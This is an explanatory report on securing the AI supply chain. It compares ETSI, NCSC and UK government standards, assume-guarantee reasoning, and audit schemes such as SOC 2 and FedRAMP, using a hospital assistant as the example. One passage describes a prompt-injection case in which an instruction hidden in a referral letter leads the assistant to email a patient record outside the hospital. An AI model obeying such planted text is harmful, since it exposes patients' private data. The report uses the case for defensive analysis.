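# Securing the AI supply chain: how security standards for platforms, systems and models fit together

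## The layers of an AI system, and who supplies each

The AI supply chain is the set of firms and products behind an AI service. It includes the chips and data centres that run the service, the trained model that produces its answers, and the software that connects the model to its users. One company rarely supplies all of these. Each supplier has its own security standards, contracts and legal obligations to meet, and relies on parts that other companies control.

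By November 2023, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its foreign partners published the NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, AI providers were building other firms' software, data, models and remote services into their own products. The guidelines described it as "increasingly uncommon" for a single provider to gather the data, build the model and run the service for users. The agencies warned that end users could no longer easily tell who was responsible for security. A company that builds on another firm's component is often no better placed, because it usually lacks the visibility or expertise to judge the risks it is taking on.

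### Platform, system and model

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, has written one standard for the platforms that support AI services and another for the models and systems that run on them. The European Union recognises it as one of three European standards organisations, and it has more than 900 member organisations in over 60 countries (ETSI, 2026). Its vocabulary is a convenient starting point for describing these layers.

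An AI computing platform is the hardware, basic software and supporting services on which developers train and run models. ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) defines it as a computing platform "intended to host AI applications". An AI system is the working product. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) defines it as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The model is the trained component inside the system. The 2026 document defines it as a trained "computer program", and the 2025 document defines it as a "mathematical construct". In practice, a model comes as a set of files. The most valuable files hold the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has those files can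 copy them.

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that reads patient records, answers doctors' questions about them and drafts discharge letters. It buys the assistant from a system integrator, a firm that builds models into working systems. The integrator downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for others to use, and fine-tunes it (trains it a little further) on medical text. It then connects the model to the hospital's record system and runs it on graphics processing units (GPUs), which a chip maker designed and the integrator rents from a cloud provider. Other customers rent capacity on the same machines, and each customer on a shared machine is called a tenant.

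The NCSC and its partners list three ways to get a model: train a new one, use an existing one with or without fine-tuning, or call one that somebody else hosts. If the integrator had chosen a hosted model, one outside firm would probably have looked after both the model and the platform. With open weights, the integrator does more of the work itself and has to deal separately with the model's maker and the owner of the machines.

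ETSI divides the platform again, into three layers:

- **Hardware.** This layer holds the ordinary processors, memory, disks and network cards, together with the accelerators, the chips such as GPUs and neural-network processing units (NPUs) that do the heavy arithmetic of training and running models.
- **Basic software.** The operating system sits here, along with the chip maker's programming libraries and the virtualisation software that splits one machine into several.
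- **Application enabling.** This layer faces the AI application. It contains deep learning frameworks, which are code libraries for building and running neural networks, as well as tools for developing applications and managing the platform.

ETSI's earlier report, *Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023), gives hypervisors and container engines as examples of the middle layer, and PyTorch, TensorFlow and MindSpore as examples of the top layer. It describes a typical platform as a server with GPUs or NPUs, a server operating system and the libraries for those chips.

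One supplier can provide parts of several layers, and one layer can have several suppliers. In the hospital's case, the chip maker supplies the accelerators and the libraries one layer up, while the cloud provider supplies the servers and the virtualisation software. The integrator may well install PyTorch itself, which makes it the supplier of part of the platform's top layer. ETSI's 2023 report called the lower two layers the core of the platform and the top one optional, because the top layer's contents vary with the use and mostly do not depend on the hardware. One rental agreement can therefore include the deep learning framework in "the platform" while another leaves it out, and two firms can each believe that the other is looking after the framework.

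ETSI treats the platform as a separate subject because attackers who compromise it control every application running on it, and because many applications have the same security needs, which the platform can meet once for all of them. ETSI concentrated on data centres and on edge computing, where smaller machines process data near its source. Such sites have computing power to spare for security, but their shared machines and remote access create additional threats. This focus covers the hospital's rented GPUs but not a model on a doctor's phone, although ETSI suggests that phone makers may adapt the framework.

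*Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, also has three layers, but they are bodies of practice for general cybersecurity, for AI, and for a particular sector such as health. A single hospital might need to master all three, whereas ETSI's layers are parts of an AI system that different firms can supply.

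### Who holds which role

For models and systems, ETSI sorts the parties into five groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators embed or deploy it in an infrastructure, or maintain it, whether for themselves or for others under contract. Data custodians control the permissions and integrity of the data it uses. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the model or system. Affected entities are people and technologies that the system affects, even if they don't interact with it.

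One organisation can hold several of these roles, and most of those in the hospital example do. The firm that published the open-weight model is a developer. The integrator is a developer because it fine-tunes the model, and a system operator because it deploys the assistant for a client. The hospital is probably a system operator too. ETSI took its roles from the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), whose table of common cases lists an organisation that only uses third-party AI components as likely to be a system operator. The hospital is also the data custodian for its patient records. ETSI expects a system to have several custodians, and here the others are the organisations that controlled the data used to train the original model. Doctors and clerks are end-users.

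Patients are harder to classify. They seem to be affected entities, but ETSI defines that group as those "not directly affected by AI systems" or by decisions based on their output. Read literally, this excludes a patient whose treatment changes because of something the assistant wrote. The same wording appears in the UK code and looks like a drafting error that was carried over.

Chip makers and cloud providers have no group of their own. A cloud provider that deploys models for its customers would count as a system operator, but one that only rents out machines does not fit any of the five definitions well, and neither do resellers. The UK government says that firms that sell models or components without developing or deploying them are unlikely to be in the code's scope, and refers them to its codes on software and on cyber governance. ETSI's platform document, written for platform designers,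 partly fills this gap.

### Standard, law, contract and certificate

A standard does not become binding just because a standards body publishes it. ETSI's *Understanding standards* uses the World Trade Organization's definition of a standard as a technical specification that a recognised body has approved for repeated use and "with which compliance is not mandatory". The EU's legal definition, which appears in ETSI's guide to writing standards, *Writing World Class Standards*, is almost the same.

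A standard usually becomes binding through a contract. Buyers often use standards to settle the technical side of a purchase, as ETSI notes in that guide. The hospital could require its integrator to meet ETSI's standard for models and systems, and the integrator could ask the cloud provider to meet the platform specification. But a contract binds only the parties who sign it. The hospital has a contract with the integrator, the integrator with the cloud provider, and the cloud provider with the chip maker. The integrator's only tie to the model's developer may be the licence that came with the weights. If a flaw in the GPUs exposed patient records, the hospital would have a contractual claim against the integrator but not against the chip maker.

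A law applies to a supplier whether or not the supplier has agreed to it, and public authorities can enforce it. Laws also define their own roles. ETSI points out that under the EU's AI Act, a developer can be a "provider" and a system operator can be a "deployer". Legislators often state a duty in general terms and leave the engineering detail to a standard. A standard produced for this purpose at the European Commission's request is called a harmonised standard. Following it is voluntary, but ETSI explains that manufacturers can use it to prove that their products comply with the law.

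A certificate is an assessor's statement that a product or organisation met a given standard at the time of assessment. It does not create a duty. The process that leads to it is called a conformity assessment. The date on the certificate matters a good deal for AI. In January 2026 ETSI (2026) called "point-in-time audits" insufficient for systems that change through updates, retraining and new data. If the integrator fine-tunes the hospital's model again a week after an audit, the certificate describes the previous model. In the same month, a notice from the British technology trade body techUK, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, listed ETSI's document for assessing conformity with the model and system standard as still in development.

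In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A supplier that claims to meet the standard has to satisfy every "shall" that applies to it, but it can decline a "should" without losing the claim. ETSI writes in its platform specification that a platform "should support" the baseline requirements for models and systems, so the formal link between its two standards, from the lower layer to the upper ones, is a recommendation. Even a "shall" does not turn a voluntary document into law. The UK government defines it as a requirement "for the voluntary Code", so it applies to organisations that have chosen to follow the code.

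ETSI allows requirements, which are worded with "shall", only in its standards and specifications, not in its reports and guides. A Technical Specification needs approval only from the committee that drafted it, so it can be published quickly. A European Standard also needs approval from the national standards organisations, which then adopt it as a national standard.

### How the standards arose

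ETSI addressed platform security and model security separately, starting with the platform. In February 2023 an ETSI industry group published its platform report, which described threats and protections but could not set requirements.

Security standards for models and systems began outside ETSI, with guidelines that security agencies published in November 2023. In *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, an NCSC post from the day of publication, Claire W names the NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as the lead authors, with 21 other agencies as partners. The guidelines are mainly for firms like the hospital's integrator, which build on models that an organisation hosts or use a model through an external interface. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, open from 15 May to 9 August 2024, proposed turning the guidelines into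 a voluntary code and then taking the code to a global standards body. According to the government, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%, though people who answer a consultation are not a representative sample of the industry. The government published the code on 31 January 2025.

ETSI (2025) announced its version of the UK government's code in April 2025 as a Technical Specification, with 13 principles spread over five phases of a system's life, from design to disposal. National standards organisations approved it as a European Standard in December 2025 and had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. In January 2026, techUK reported that the UK government would soon update its code to match the European Standard.

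The platform specification followed in May 2026 and set requirements for the subject of the 2023 report. ETSI took over the report's threat analysis "without change", so the specification relies on a list of attacks from early 2023 that ETSI itself had called not exhaustive. In its June announcement, ETSI presented the specification as a contribution to "end-to-end security from platform to system to model". ETSI organised the platform specification by security requirement and security service and addressed it to one kind of reader, whereas it organised its model and system standard by lifecycle phase and divided the work among several roles.

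| Document | Layer | Written for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI platform report (February 2023) | Platform | Platform developers and users | Nobody |
| NCSC guidelines (November 2023) | System, including the model in it | Providers of AI systems | Nobody |
| UK government code (January 2025) | Model and system | Mainly developers, system operators and data custodians | Organisations that choose to follow it |
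| ETSI model and system standard (April and December 2025) | Model and system | Mainly developers, system operators and data custodians | Organisations that claim to meet it or promise to in a contract |
| ETSI platform specification (May 2026) | Platform | Platform designers | Organisations that claim to meet it or promise to in a contract |

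## What a security guarantee assumes about the layers beneath it

A standard or a contract binds one supplier to protect its own layer, but the value of that protection depends on layers that other suppliers control. If the integrator in the hospital example promises that patient records will stay private inside its assistant, it relies on the cloud provider's promise to keep other tenants out, which in turn depends on the chip maker's promise. Computer scientists have worked out when such promises can be combined.

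### Guarantee, assumption, threat model and trusted computing base

A guarantee is a security property that the supplier of a layer promises to those relying on it. Suppose the integrator promises the hospital that only staff treating a patient can see that patient's record while the assistant is working on it.

An assumption is something that must be true of other layers for the guarantee to hold. The integrator assumes, among other things, that nobody outside the assistant can read the memory it is using. The integrator cannot ensure this by improving the assistant's code, because the memory belongs to the cloud provider.

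A threat model lists the attackers and attacks a protection should resist. The integrator might include outside hackers, curious hospital staff and the cloud provider's own administrators, but leave out a burglar who opens a server and attaches probes to it. Leaving out an attack amounts to assuming that someone else will prevent it. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes a way to protect models on devices outside data centres using a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that should keep code and data safe even from the machine's administrator. Its threat model excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use, tampering in the hardware supply chain, and invasive physical attacks. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of similar protections for AI agents (models that can use tools and take actions), says its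 hardware assumptions are conventional, "but they are still assumptions". The guarantees weaken if those assumptions fail.

The trusted computing base for a guarantee is the set of components whose failure would break it. "Trusted" here means relied upon, whether or not the component deserves it. For the integrator's privacy guarantee, the trusted computing base includes the code that checks a doctor's permissions, the operating system, the virtualisation software, and the GPU with its driver. It excludes the power supply, because a power cut doesn't reveal anyone's record. If the integrator also promised that the assistant would always be available, the trusted computing base for that promise would include the power supply.

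Researchers disagree about whether the model belongs among the components that a security guarantee has to trust. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, includes the model weights and the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) includes only the protective hardware and the software that isolates agents and controls their contact with the outside world. Models and prompts stay untrusted until the system has measured them, which means recording exactly which versions it is running. The two papers consider different guarantees. The cloud design mainly protects secrecy and integrity against the cloud operator and other tenants, and it does not try to defend against a component that an attacker compromises after the check. The survey also covers attacks that mislead the model.

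A model is hard to rely on because the same prompt can produce different outputs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a policy, and that provable defences built on one may be impossible. If the integrator only instructs the model to keep other patients' records secret, the privacy guarantee depends on the model's behaviour. The integrator can avoid part of this problem by having the record system check the doctor's permissions before releasing anything. The model then never receives records that the doctor may not see, and so cannot disclose them.

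### How guarantees combine

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method for verifying a large system from separate proofs about its parts. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits the method to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli and calls it a central tool in model checking, the automated checking of a system against a specification. Each part has a contract, which *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) writes as a pair (A, G) of assumptions and guarantees. Under the definitions in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023), a component satisfies its contract if it delivers G in every environment that meets A. The contract requires nothing in other environments, so a component can fail badly there without breaking it.

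With two layers, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Layer 1 ensures G1, provided that A1 is true.
2. Layer 2 ensures G2, provided that A2 is true.
3. A1 is true.
4. G1 implies A2.
5. Therefore G2 holds.

An audit of layer 1 tests whether guarantee G1 holds when assumption A1 does, and an audit of layer 2 does the same for G2 and A2. Neither audit necessarily tests whether A1 is true or whether G1 implies A2. If either is false, G2 may still hold by luck or because something else makes A2 true, but this reasoning no longer justifies relying on it.

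In the hospital's case, layer 1 is the rented platform and layer 2 is the assistant:

- **A1:** the chips keep tenants' memory apart as the chip maker documents.
- **G1:** no tenant can read another tenant's memory.
- **A2:** nobody outside the assistant can read the memory it is using.
- **G2:** only staff treating a patient can see the record while the assistant is working on it.

If the chips work as documented, G1 holds and other tenants on the machine cannot read the integrator's memory. But G1 covers only other tenants, and A2 rules out access by anyone, including the cloud provider's administrators, so G1 doesn't imply A2. An administrator could read a patient's record even if the cloud provider and the integrator had both kept their contracts.

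The integrator could pay for a stronger G1, such as a TEE that also shuts out administrators. G1 would then imply A2, but A1 would also have to include the claim that the TEE withstands people with physical access to the machine, and researchers have broken TEEs that way. Alternatively, the integrator could weaken G2 and tell the hospital that the provider's administrators can see records. The hospital could then decide whether background checks and a confidentiality clause are enough.

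Checking whether G1 implies A2 requires a common vocabulary. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses the term "bridge formula" for a statement that is both one component's guarantee and the other's assumption, and its rule lets that statement mention only actions the two components share. Suppliers' documents rarely share a vocabulary in this way. A cloud provider writes about tenants and virtual machines, while a hospital writes about patients and staff, so someone has to translate between them before checking whether the provider's guarantee covers the hospital's assumption.

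When layers combine, any assumption that no layer satisfies remains. In the version of composition in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008), the combined system keeps both components' assumptions, except where one component's guarantee satisfies the other's assumption. The hospital has to satisfy the rest. For example, it might have to close the accounts of staff who leave, because neither the integrator nor the cloud provider knows who they are. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* also removes the internal variables that only connect one component to another, which it treats as irrelevant to the user of the combined contract. That is sensible once someone has proved that the components fit. But if a hospital sees only its integrator's contract, the connection to the cloud provider is missing from the document, and perhaps nobody has checked it.

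### Why circular reliance needs its own proof

Two guarantees can each depend on the other. The cloud provider may promise to keep tenants apart provided that no tenant's software corrupts the GPU driver. The integrator may promise that its software will not corrupt the driver provided that the platform keeps attackers out of that software. Both conditional promises are true if both guarantees hold, but they are also true if both guarantees fail. If an attacker gets into the assistant and corrupts the driver, each supplier can blame the other.

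The simplest assume-guarantee rule does not support circular reasoning, as *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) notes. Induction over time is one way to make such reasoning sound. The suppliers first show that both guarantees hold when the machine starts, perhaps because it boots from software they have checked. They then show that if both guarantees have held up to a given moment, each will hold at the next. Since neither guarantee can be the first to fail, both always hold. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) cites work by Misra and Chandy from 1981 as an example of this approach.

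That argument works for promises that something bad will never happen, but promises that something good will eventually happen are harder. Suppose the cloud provider promises to install a security patch once the integrator confirms that the assistant works with it, and the integrator promises to confirm this once the patch is installed. Both can wait for ever without breaking their promises. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) traces a separate line of proof methods for such promises, including a rule by McMillan for circular ones. The practical remedy in a contract is to set a date by which one party must act, whatever the other does.

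### Where the chain breaks

An assumption can't be checked unless someone has written it down. For example, the integrator's engineers may have tested the assistant on machines that wiped GPU memory between customers, and assumed this would always happen. If the cloud provider never promised to wipe the memory, the next customer might find fragments of patient records in it.

Writing everything down does not help if a "shall" that the integrator must satisfy depends on a platform feature that the platform's standard only recommends with a "should". Both suppliers can then comply even if the feature is missing. This can happen under ETSI's standards, because its platform specification only recommends support for the requirements on models and systems. The integrator has to find a platform with the feature, require the feature in the contract or build a substitute.

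Two suppliers can also promise "confidentiality" against different attackers. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* assumes an adversary who controls the cloud infrastructure and could presumably open a server. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* excludes invasive physical attacks. If an integrator relied on the edge paper's protections to meet the cloud paper's goals, the upper layer's threat model would cover a dishonest technician who opened a server, but the lower layer's would not.

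Changes after an assessment can break a link that used to hold. In *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007), one contract dominates another when it has weaker assumptions and stronger promises. By this test, a new GPU driver that needs nothing extra and promises no less can replace the old one without invalidating the reasoning about the layers above it. If the new driver is safe only with a certain setting switched on, it assumes more than the old one did, and somebody has to check that setting on every machine. The test is hard to apply to a fine-tuned model because nobody has a full statement of what the old or the new version guarantees. Some changes leave two suppliers with requirements that conflict. For instance, a cloud provider may require driver updates within days, while the integrator's certificate covers one fixed version of the driver.

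Finally, one cause can break several layers at once. As an illustrative baseline, suppose instead that failures are independent, that the assistant needs three layers, and that each layer fails in 2% of years. If any one failure is fatal, the chance that all three layers hold for a year is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94.1%. The system therefore fails in 5.9% of years, almost three times the rate for a single layer. Cutting each layer's rate to 1% would reduce the total to 3.0%, which is a good reason to improve layers one at a time.

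When barriers back each other up, an attacker has to get past all of them. If two barriers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together only 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10). Suppose instead that half of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause, such as a stolen administrator password that opens both. The shared cause defeats both barriers 5% of the time, and separate failures that coincide add about 0.3%, for a total of roughly 5.3%. The second barrier is still worth having, but the pair fails about five times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

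A shared cause would slightly help the three-layer chain, because failures that coincide affect fewer years in total. It is harmful when a buyer relies on one layer to catch another's failure, since both could fail together. Possible shared causes in an AI service include a common GPU driver, a single cloud account that controls everything, and memory faults such as Rowhammer, in which repeated access to one row of memory corrupts neighbouring rows.

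### "Every layer complies, so the whole is secure"

A hospital that holds a certificate from every supplier needs five premises to conclude that its assistant is secure. The conclusion may be reasonable, but each premise is open to objection.

1. **Every layer really complies.** A buyer usually sees the certificate and not the evidence behind it. In March 2026, IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reported an anonymous whistleblower's claim that Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, had fabricated evidence for two common security certifications and steered customers to auditors who approved reports without proper scrutiny. Delve disputes the claims and attributes similarities between reports to standard templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Several customers, including the AI companies Lovable and 11x, announced that they were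 moving to rivals. If the certifications are flawed, as IANS noted, the liability may fall on companies that relied on them.

2. **A layer that complies delivers its guarantee.** Compliance is evidence of this, but it isn't proof. Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, promises only that a product which meets its assurance requirements is less likely to contain exploitable vulnerabilities.

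3. **Every layer's assumptions are true.** Assessors often take these as given. Three clean reports can therefore rest on one unchecked assumption.

4. **Together, the guarantees cover everything the hospital needs.** An attacker could hide an instruction in a referral letter, and the assistant might obey it and send a patient's record to an outside address. The chips would have kept tenants apart and the administrators would have stayed out. *SoK* blames failures of this kind on trusting retrieved text and letting the model use tools unchecked, so the weakness lies in how the integrator put the parts together.

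5. **All of this is true at the same time.** The cloud provider's audit may date from March and the integrator's from August, and there may never have been a day on which both certificates described the versions then running.

If all five premises are true, the conclusion follows, at least for attackers included in every layer's threat model. Certificates are evidence that each layer complies and weaker evidence that each layer works. They provide little evidence about assumptions, coverage or timing, which depend on how a particular buyer combines the layers. Certificates therefore don't prove the conclusion, but a buyer who has them is still usually better off than one who doesn't.

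### How Common Criteria, SOC 2 and FedRAMP handle the gaps

Product evaluators, accountants and government buyers were dealing with security guarantees that depend on lower layers before AI services existed. Their schemes differ in who must check that the lower layers provide what the guarantee assumes.

A Common Criteria evaluation is based on a document called a security target, which separates what the product must achieve from what its surroundings must achieve. The evaluators examine only the product. They treat assumptions about the surroundings as true, and these assumptions "are not tested in any way". Common Criteria justifies this on practical grounds, since checking everything might cost too much and another evaluation may already have covered part of it. For example, if an operating system is secure only when a firewall blocks most traffic, the customer can buy an evaluated firewall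 and configure it to do so.

The treatment of third-party components is more troubling for AI. If a component cannot be evaluated because the evidence is unavailable, it counts as part of the surroundings, and the security target must include the objective that the component works as intended. An open-weight model would probably be treated this way if its developer had released little besides the weights. The hospital could then hold a valid certificate for an assistant whose most important component nobody had examined.

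Buyers have to check for themselves that the security target addresses their own security problem, that their operating environment meets the stated objectives, and that they have followed the developer's guidance. If any of these is untrue, they cannot rely on the associated assurance.

Common Criteria also has a procedure for checking how two layers fit together, which the smartcard industry uses. Evaluators first assess the chip, then assess it together with the card's software, reusing the earlier results and testing the finished product for weaknesses. The chip's evaluator writes a report for the second evaluator, describing the attacks considered, the tests performed and the remaining vulnerabilities. The software may rely only on chip functions that the first evaluation covered, and the firm that combines the two must show that the product meets the chip's integration requirements.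 In effect, the second evaluator checks whether the chip's guarantees (G1) imply the software's assumptions (A2). The finished card can earn a rating for resistance to highly capable attackers.

This composite evaluation works for products in which one component sits on top of another. Common Criteria also describes components that communicate over a network and components embedded in a larger product, but it has no specific method for either arrangement. The hospital's assistant involves all three arrangements, since it runs on rented GPUs, exchanges data with the record system over a network, and has a deep learning framework embedded in its own program. An embedded arrangement usually has no separation between components, so one may be able to bypass or alter another's protections.

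In a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor gives an opinion on a firm's controls over the services it provides, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) explains that if the firm relies on a subcontractor, its management may include the subcontractor's services in the examination or carve them out. If they are carved out, the report must still describe those services and the types of control that the firm expects the subcontractor to have, according to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*.

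METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs its evaluation platform largely on Amazon Web Services (AWS). The audit in METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) did not cover AWS, and the auditors approved the design of METR's controls on the condition that AWS applied the controls METR had assumed. The report lists two of these assumed controls, the physical protection of data centres and the destruction of old hardware. It does not list isolation between AWS customers, although METR uses AWS's virtual machines. METR reviews AWS's own SOC 2 report every year and may well check for isolation there, but a reader of METR's report alone cannot tell whether it does.

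The report is also a good example of being clear about the date an audit opinion covers. The opinion applies to 1 August 2025, although the auditors signed it on 16 December. METR disclosed that it had changed its main internal service after the examination date, from an older tool, Vivaria, to Inspect Action.

Customers can also have duties under a SOC 2 report, known as complementary user entity controls. METR lists none, but the British cloud firm ANS (2025) made its claim of effective security for the year to July 2025 conditional on controls at both its subcontractors and its customers. For the hospital, a typical control would be closing former employees' accounts. Deloitte (2025) advises readers of these reports to ask whether they have put every such control in place and whether they also need the subcontractors' reports. Firms that carve out a subcontractor still have to monitor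 it, but they often think they have no further duties towards it in their own report, which Linford & Co, an audit firm, calls a mistake.

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for certifying the cloud services that federal agencies use, leaves much of the work to the agencies. An agency can inherit security controls from a certified cloud service, so it doesn't have to build or test them again. If that service inherits controls from another certified service underneath, the agency must also understand and monitor the lower service wherever it affects the agency's use. FedRAMP's *Ongoing Agency Authorization* says, "Do not expect FedRAMP or other agencies to monitor these systems for you!" An agency that does not monitor the service properly must accept the risk.

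FedRAMP also limits the age of evidence. Under the rules FedRAMP (2026) published in June, an applicant for any class above the lowest needs an independent assessment completed within the previous three months. An assessor can update an older one, up to nine months old, by reviewing what has changed. For the lowest class, a SOC 2 Type 2 report from the past year can serve as the underlying assessment. If that report carves out a subcontractor, the agency may still have to find out what the subcontractor does.

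In Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap*, Wickey Wang proposes SOC-style reports for the AI supply chain, with evidence at each handover between four layers: model companies, product companies, the enterprises that use AI, and the teams that implement it. The proposal has no separate layer for chip makers or cloud providers. A model company could therefore issue a clean report that excludes the data centre where its model runs, and a hospital using the model would have to ask about the GPUs itself.

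## What a computing platform must provide

The hospital's integrator needs to know what its cloud provider guarantees about the rented GPUs. ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) lists requirements that both firms can refer to. ETSI wrote it for designers of data-centre and edge platforms, so the integrator has no duties under it but can copy its clauses into a contract.

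ETSI divides the requirements into a baseline, which protects the platform itself, and seven security services, which protect the models, data and logs of the firms that use the platform. In ETSI's *Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023), the report that the specification extends, a service works only when it is called. The platform checks its own software automatically, but it encrypts a model file only when an application sends the file to the encryption service. If the integrator's programmers never make that call, the hospital's model may remain unencrypted even though the platform offers all seven services. ETSI suggests building encryption into the normal steps of saving and loading a file, so that programmers don't have to remember it. ETSI's announcement of the specification refers to a "secure by default" platform, which is a fair description of the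 baseline but less so of services that an application has to call.

### The baseline

| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Disabling debug ports after manufacture; controlling physical access; banning remote use of the root account; admitting only authenticated and authorised parties | Nothing further |
| Integrity | Secure boot | Checking that a model is unaltered before running it |
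| Data protection | Protecting AI data on its way to and from the platform; exchanging it only with authenticated and authorised parties; backing up system settings | Nothing further |
| Audit | Logging events that affect models and data; controlling access to the logs | Making logs impossible to alter |
| Response | Nothing | Monitoring network traffic; detecting intrusions and anomalies |
| Resilience | Nothing | Monitoring the accelerators' temperature and power; a safe mode for recovery |

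The rules on access are the strictest. In 2023 ETSI recommended either disabling debug ports, which engineers use to inspect a chip's internals, or controlling access to them. Designers must now do both. The rules also ban remote use of the root account, which can change anything on a machine, so a stolen root password is not enough to take over a server from outside.

In secure boot, the machine starts from code that nobody can alter, which verifies the next program before running it, and each program does the same for the next. ETSI doesn't specify how far this chain of checks must reach, so a designer could check only the main processor's software and still argue that the platform had secure boot. An advisory annex recommends one protected starting point in the main processor and another in each accelerator, because an accelerator starts up from its own firmware, the built-in software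 that controls a chip.

No clause requires remote attestation, in which a machine sends signed evidence of what it is running. ETSI mentions it in an example of how to meet the secure boot requirement and in advisory annexes. So the cloud provider must check its start-up software but doesn't have to show the integrator the result.

Everything under response and resilience is a recommendation, so a platform can comply even if it cannot detect an intruder. It must record events that affect models and data. These records may help investigators reconstruct an attack, but an intruder might have altered them by then.

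### The seven services

| Service | Required | Recommended | Interface for applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection in storage and transit | Keeping models and datasets confidential | Keys that each tenant manages; decryption tied to one accelerator; integrity checks before use | Encrypt/decrypt |
| Protection in processing | Secure, isolated environments | A protected link between processor and accelerator; resistance to denial of service; anomaly detection | Security management |
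| Accelerator isolation | Exclusive use; quotas; restricted access; separate network traffic | Isolation in hardware; separation of prompts, data and reasoning | Isolated resource allocation |
| Training recovery | Detecting faults at chip, server and network level; resuming training | Nothing further | None of its own |
| Inference-attack detection | Nothing | The whole service | Inference attack detection |
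| Log protection | Accepting users' logs; restricting access, including by administrators | Preventing or revealing alterations; backups; transfer to a trusted third party | Log protection and verification |
| Model bill of materials | Nothing, unless the platform offers the service | The service itself | Model bill-of-materials inventory |

In 2023, ETSI recommended a three-level hierarchy of encryption keys. A key fixed in the hardware at the factory protects a key for each tenant. Each tenant's key protects a separate key for each of that tenant's models and datasets, and cannot unlock another tenant's files.

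At an edge site, a model's owner can also tie the model's key to a single accelerator. Suppose the integrator installs a copy of the assistant on a server in the hospital's basement. The accelerator encrypts the model's key with its own factory key, so someone who steals the disk cannot decrypt the model on another machine. But when the assistant starts, the platform decrypts the model and passes it to the application in readable form, so from then on the model needs a different kind of protection.

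That is the purpose of the second service. ETSI requires "secure and isolated environments" for models and data in use, but it doesn't specify which attackers they must keep out. An annex describes a strong design called confidential computing, which works roughly as follows:

1. An administrator requests a protected environment, and the platform checks that the administrator has permission and that enough capacity is free.
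2. The main processor checks and sets up its part of the environment inside a TEE, then asks the accelerator to do the same.
3. The accelerator reports a measurement of what it has set up, and the processor verifies it.
4. If the security policy calls for encryption, the two agree a key for the data that will pass between them.

In this design, even the operating system's root administrator and the virtualisation software's administrator cannot get into the environment. But the annex is only advice, so a provider could instead use ordinary virtual machines, whose memory the provider's administrators may be able to read.

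Training recovery lets a long training run continue after a failure, because starting again would be expensive. The platform monitors its hardware, its system software and the training program. In the 2023 procedure, it saves the intermediate results when something goes wrong, deals with the cause and resumes from the same point. But results saved during a failure may be damaged, and if an attacker had been tampering with the training for days, resuming would preserve the tampering. Restarting from a clean copy saved earlier in the run would be safer.

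A platform that trains models must have monitoring that detects faults and attacks at several levels, but this monitoring is optional for a platform that only runs them. The integrator would benefit from it while fine-tuning the hospital's model, but not necessarily once doctors were using the model.

The log service lets the integrator store the assistant's logs with the platform and check them later. ETSI suggested a Merkle tree, in which the platform computes a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of each log file, then combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. Altering any file changes the final hash, and comparing the hashes further down the tree shows which file changed. The method depends on protecting the original hash, which ETSI suggested keeping in secure hardware or on a remote server. The method also can't correct a log that was false when it arrived.

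The last service, the model bill of materials, gives a model's developer signed proof of its records of the data and base models used in training.

### Accelerator isolation, step by step

Several tenants can share one GPU if the platform divides it between them. Suppose a GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the cloud provider sells the integrator half of the memory and half of the computing units. ETSI described the procedure in 2023, and the 2026 specification refers designers back to it:

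1. The administrator enters the integrator's quota through the security management interface.
2. The management software passes the quota to an isolation module in the accelerator, which creates a partition with 40 gigabytes of memory and its own computing units.
3. When a doctor asks a question, the assistant's request and data reach the isolation module through the resource allocation interface. In a cloud, the virtualisation software can make this call.
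4. The module uses the tenant's identity and the amount of computing requested to choose the right partition, and sends the data there.
5. The partition does the computation, and the module returns the result.

Other tenants must not be able to access the partition, which protects the patient records in its memory. The integrator must also stay within its quota, so that a faulty or malicious program in one partition cannot take resources from the others. If tenants reach the accelerators over a network, ETSI also requires a way to separate their traffic, because partitioning the chip does not protect data crossing a shared network.

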